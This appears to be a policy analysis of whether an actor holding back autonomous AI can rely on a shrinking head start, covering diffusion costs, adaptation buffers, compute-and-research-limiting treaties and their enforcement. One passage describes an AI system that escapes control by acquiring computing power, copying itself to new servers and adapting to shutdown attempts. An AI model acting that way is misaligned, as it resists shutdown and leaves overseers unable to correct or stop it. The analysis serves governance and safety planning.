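As time passes without a release, the estimated lifetime grows, but by less than the time that has passed. If no open-weight model has matched the closed one by month 5 of the example, the release must fall between months 5 and 7, and the rival will arrive between months 6 and 8. The average arrival has moved back from month 6.5 to month 7, but it is now only two months away, which is exactly as long as the hedger needs.

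## Whether a head start buys only temporary defence

The hedger in the worked example can put off its decision for three to six months. This suggests a general objection to hedging. Capabilities spread, so everyone can eventually build AI at any fixed level of danger. Waiting then only postpones the choice between fielding autonomous AI and facing rivals who have it.

Toner makes the first half of this objection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a blog post from April 2025 that distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government can watch the frontier by concentrating on the few developers with the largest clusters. To keep a fixed capability out of everyone's hands, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid, it has to watch more people every year as costs fall. Toner compares this to a world in which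 a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to investigate anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it. She writes about terrorists and criminals, but a hedger that fears autonomous AI also has a fixed threshold in mind.

### What the objection assumes

The objection assumes that costs keep falling, that the danger threshold stays fixed, that waiting does not help the hedger, and that fielding a system would protect the hedger for longer.

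There is strong evidence that costs will keep falling, but how long a head start lasts could vary widely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²⁴ operations in two years. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ operations to train today. The table shows how long algorithmic progress alone would take to reduce that to the 10²⁴ operations those 16 chips could perform.

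| Yearly fall in the compute required | Years until a two-year run on 16 H100s is enough |
|---|---|
| 3x | 6.3 |
| 6x | 3.9 |
| 16x | 2.5 |
| 60x | 1.7 |

Including the time for the training run, a small group would have the system in roughly four to eight years. A near-peer company or state would have it far sooner, and releasing the weights would make it available at once to everyone with the hardware to run it. How long a head start lasts therefore depends on the rival and on whether the weights are released.

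The danger threshold is less fixed than the objection implies. A program that exploits a software flaw is harmless once everyone has installed the fix, so better defences raise the capability an attacker needs. The threshold can also drop. Toner warns that someone may find techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Waiting may also make autonomous AI safer to field. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of safety research at the normal pace cuts the risk at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been, and a 12-month pause lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. These figures are assumptions. Gan took the 75% and 40% from the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research to match. But if a year of research helps even half as much, a hedger that has to field its system next year is better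 off than one that fields it now.

The weakest assumption is that fielding a system would protect the hedger for longer than waiting. A hedger that starts today will have autonomous AI to itself only until a rival arrives, which is as long as it could otherwise have waited. Fielding may even bring that date forward, because rivals can distil a system that the hedger sells. It gives longer protection only if the hedger uses its lead to gain something permanent.

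### Renewing the lead

A hedger could keep training better models without deploying them, and so rebuild its lead as fast as it erodes. Pilz and colleagues found that better training methods also help the largest developers, so a rich hedger could stay ahead for a long time.

Renewing the lead fails if the hedger's progress reaches its rivals. In the catch-up model, a leader at full pace keeps its lead, but its follower has more to copy and reaches the leader's present level in half the time. Renewing the lead therefore works best when relative strength matters, as when one side's hacking tools face the other's defences, and does little about a level of capability that is dangerous for anyone to reach.

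A hedger must also protect each new model from theft. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. A hedger's nearly finished system would probably qualify. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. A hedger that keeps renewing its lead therefore builds up a stock of models that a thief needs to reach only once. Developers also save many copies of the weights during training, and nobody knows how to prove to an outsider that every copy is gone, so a hedger that later wanted to reassure its rivals by giving up its models could not show that it had done so.

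### Building defences in the time available

Temporary protection is enough if it lasts until permanent defences are ready. Toner calls the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by forecasting earlier or by delaying the spread. In 2025, she thought the buffer for one biological threat had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known pathogens.

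If the forecast comes F months before the leading developer reaches the capability, and others follow L months after the leader, the buffer is F + L months. AISI measured an L of 4 to 7 months for hacking skills, so a forecast six months ahead would give defenders 10 to 13 months. If securing a country's power grid took two years, the grid would remain exposed for 11 to 14 months. Each month of earlier warning reduces that exposure as much as a month of slower diffusion does, and may be easier to get.

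*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what defenders could do with the time a head start gives them. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability without changing the capability itself or who has it. People can make harmful use harder or more costly (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). The table gives some of the paper's examples.

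| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | International agreements to trace and prosecute attackers | AI tools that find and fix flaws | Backup power and drills for restarting the grid |
| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limits on automating high-stakes decisions | Human approval and audits | Powers to remove harmful AI systems from critical roles |

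Because leading developers usually discover dangerous capabilities first, Pilz and colleagues also advise them to test their models for these capabilities, warn governments and help supply defences before others catch up. Governments can then restrict the other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. A hedger is well placed to give such warnings, though if it has stopped short of the threshold, it can only estimate what a finished system would do.

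Defences often arrive late. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. The institutions responsible may lack staff, money or authority, and countries have to coordinate. Even software fixes can reach users too late to stop an attack, as GLM-5.3's work on Firefox showed. An attacker may also need only one of the many targets that defenders have to protect. If 99% of a country's 500 utilities finished their upgrades in time, five would still be exposed.

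Defenders may face several threats at once. If a new dangerous capability appeared every six months and each took two years to defend against, defenders would need to run four programmes at the same time to keep up. Toner concedes that her strategy might fail if AI advances that quickly.

Some threats may have no adequate defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model for predicting protein structures may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Scher and colleagues expect at least one new technology to be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against, with biological weapons as a possible example. They do not predict which technologies these will be, but one would be enough to defeat a strategy that relied only on adaptation.

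Autonomous AI that escapes control is another difficult case. Toner leaves it out of her argument because people have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do include loss of control, but most of their measures work only if people can still overrule the system. Barnett considers a system that can acquire computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down. He cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even those might fail, since some data centres have shielding. Adaptation therefore works better against misuse than against loss of control, and fear of losing control is one of the main reasons a hedger might hold back.

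### Whether cheaper AI helps defenders as much

Falling costs also give defenders better tools. Heim and Pilz suggest that leading developers could use their strongest models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if attackers' models became about as good, a developer with more chips could run more copies of its own model or run them faster. Bernardi and colleagues report that two American government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding flaws to spread.

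A head start gives the largest advantage against individuals and small groups. A well-resourced state may have models close to the frontier, in which case the outcome depends on whether the technology helps attackers or defenders more.

This reply raises a further problem for a hedger, because defensive AI works only if someone deploys it. Pilz and colleagues point out that a cybersecurity system might need access to sensitive networks and permission to make decisions in real time without human oversight. Such a system would count as autonomous AI, so the hedger might have to deploy narrow autonomous systems to keep withholding a general one. If it holds back because it doubts that anyone can control autonomous systems, it has the same reason to distrust defensive ones.

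### The pressure to act early

Whoever holds a head start that is about to expire is tempted to use it. In the worked example, the risk of coming second quadruples if the hedger waits a fourth month. Someone in the hedger's government or company will probably argue for starting at once, and rivals will expect this.

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a state that believes it is losing, rightly or wrongly, might take extreme steps, such as setting off a nuclear explosion at high altitude. This could destroy the electronics in data centres across hundreds of kilometres without directly harming people. A hedger could provoke such an attack just by showing that it had become confident of winning.

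A short lifetime also makes acting first less valuable, although this counterargument is an inference rather than a published result. Let W be the lifetime of the head start, which is also the time the hedger would have autonomous AI to itself if it started today. Let b be the value of each of those months and K the expected cost of fielding the system early, including the risk of losing control of it. Starting now pays only if

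bW > K.

If b is 1 and K is 10, acting early is worth 14 with a head start of 24 months but −4 with one of 6 months. The hedger also loses little by waiting while it can still finish first, since each month of delay shortens its sole possession by only one month.

This reasoning fails if a brief lead can become permanent. Suppose the hedger has a probability p of turning its W months alone into lasting dominance, worth V. Acting early is then worthwhile if bW + pV > K, and a large enough V can outweigh the other terms. The race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* in effect set p to 1 by assuming that the first obedient AGI dominates completely.

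Nuclear weapons are one reason to expect a lower value, because a country that can still retaliate with them is hard to dominate, however good its rival's AI is. In an interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani treat it as an open question whether AI could remove that ability, for example by locating and destroying all of an adversary's weapons. In Gan's example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, two equally capable countries can sustain a pause only if a cheater would need a lead of at least 6.9 months to win outright. If three months were enough, neither could safely rely on catching the other's cheating in time.

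The size of the gap also affects whether rivals can make a deal. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is within a certain range. If the head start changes while the hedger waits, the gap could move out of that range, and a deal might no longer be possible.

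### Slowing the decay

If a head start is valuable mainly because it provides time, a hedger might try to make it last longer. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines a related problem, listing 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and rating how reversible each would be.

| Reversibility | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; development or release of catastrophically dangerous models |
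| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; advances in training across many small clusters |
| Reversible | States refusing international inspection; political influence of AI companies |

Cheaper methods and released weights, which shorten a head start most, are both in the top row. Barnett adds that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early.

Most of Barnett's proposals stop short of a halt. Governments would track stocks of AI chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying it. They would also keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and require developers to report capabilities and incidents. These steps would help a hedger see that rivals were catching up, but would not by themselves stop methods from improving. He thinks restraining AI for more than a few months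 would probably require some limits on research.

Scher, Barnett and their colleagues at MIRI had already drafted an agreement with such limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new models of that scale. Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in monitored facilities, where they could still run existing models.

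The agreement restricts research because better methods would undermine the limits on chips. If training becomes 3x more efficient each year, one H100 will be able to do what 16 do now after two and a half years. At 16x a year, this takes one year. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the required compute by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of progress at 3x a year.

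Parties to the agreement would therefore stop research that makes general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. They would exempt research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

Even an imperfect restriction could help. If it cut the yearly improvement in methods from 6x to 2x, a firm with a thirty-fifth of the necessary budget would have to wait 62 months instead of 24, assuming chips don't improve. But the restriction wouldn't affect anyone who already had suitable weights.

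The agreement would not end hedging either. Its members would keep their chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that withdrew might be able to build superintelligence quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen the time this would take to a decade or more, but they prefer to keep the benefits of existing AI and rely on inspection. Members would therefore still hedge, but they would monitor one another and progress more slowly.

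### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in AI, and that it might expose secrets to foreign inspectors. They justify this by pointing to a risk of human extinction that many experts put at around 10%. A hedger with a much lower estimate would weigh these drawbacks differently, especially if it could get most of the delay from better security.

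Enforcement would be hard. Barnett's earlier study found that much useful research needs only a handful of chips, and the agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would therefore have to watch people more than machines. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But some of them could move to countries outside the agreement, and governments may refuse inspectors access to classified programmes. Watching people would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves, and AI already speeds up development at Anthropic.

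Restrictions would also make AI research less open. The agreement would forbid funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Scher and colleagues find a precedent in America's Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it. The courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional when applied to private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues point out that openness, despite its risks, encourages innovation, spreads decision-making power and lets outsiders examine the models. Safety researchers who need open models would lose some of these benefits too.

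An authority able to track chips and researchers could abuse its power. Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, so two governments would decide what everyone else may study. Scher and colleagues reply that without such an authority, one to ten people might control the first superintelligence, which would be worse. This reply depends on superintelligence coming soon and on its developers being able to control it, but Scher and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone yet knows how to control it.

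Toner considers indefinite nonproliferation ineffective and damaging to freedom, but supports modest delays that give defenders time. Delaying open releases by a year would lengthen the buffer in the power-grid example to between 22 and 25 months, about as long as the two-year project needs. Toner and MIRI disagree partly about which danger comes first. A delay of a year or two makes sense against hackers who will get the technology anyway, but if the danger is a system that nobody can control, it helps only if researchers learn how to control it in time.

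### When hedging is enough

Hedging can be a stable policy if the head start stops shrinking and a short lead is not decisive. To stop the shrinking would require limits on both chips and research, no release of weights beyond the danger threshold, and inspections fast enough to catch a cheater while there is still time to respond. These conditions did not hold in late 2026, when the best open-weight models were only months behind. Even an agreement might not last long enough. The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation lasts only 25.5 months even if both countries also commit to verified safety research.

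Hedging requires less if it is only a bridge to some other protection. The hedger needs to name that protection and have good reason to expect it before the head start runs out. Three to six months might be enough to fix a known class of software flaws, secure the hedger's own weights or negotiate a delay in releases. Rebuilding a power grid would take far longer. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* predicts that provably secure software will be among the first major benefits of advanced AI, and that large-scale deployment of defensive weapons will come last because it depends on new manufacturing capacity. A hedger with little time should therefore prioritise software.

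The ability to build autonomous AI is not always a substitute for already having it. A hedger that needs two months to build it can't do so in time to stop an attack that is over in hours. If only a system that acts without waiting for human approval can stop such an attack, the hedger has to field one beforehand, preferably one limited to defence. Against a weapon that no defence can stop, fielding autonomous AI would not help either, and the hedger would have to rely on deterring the weapon's use or slowing its spread.
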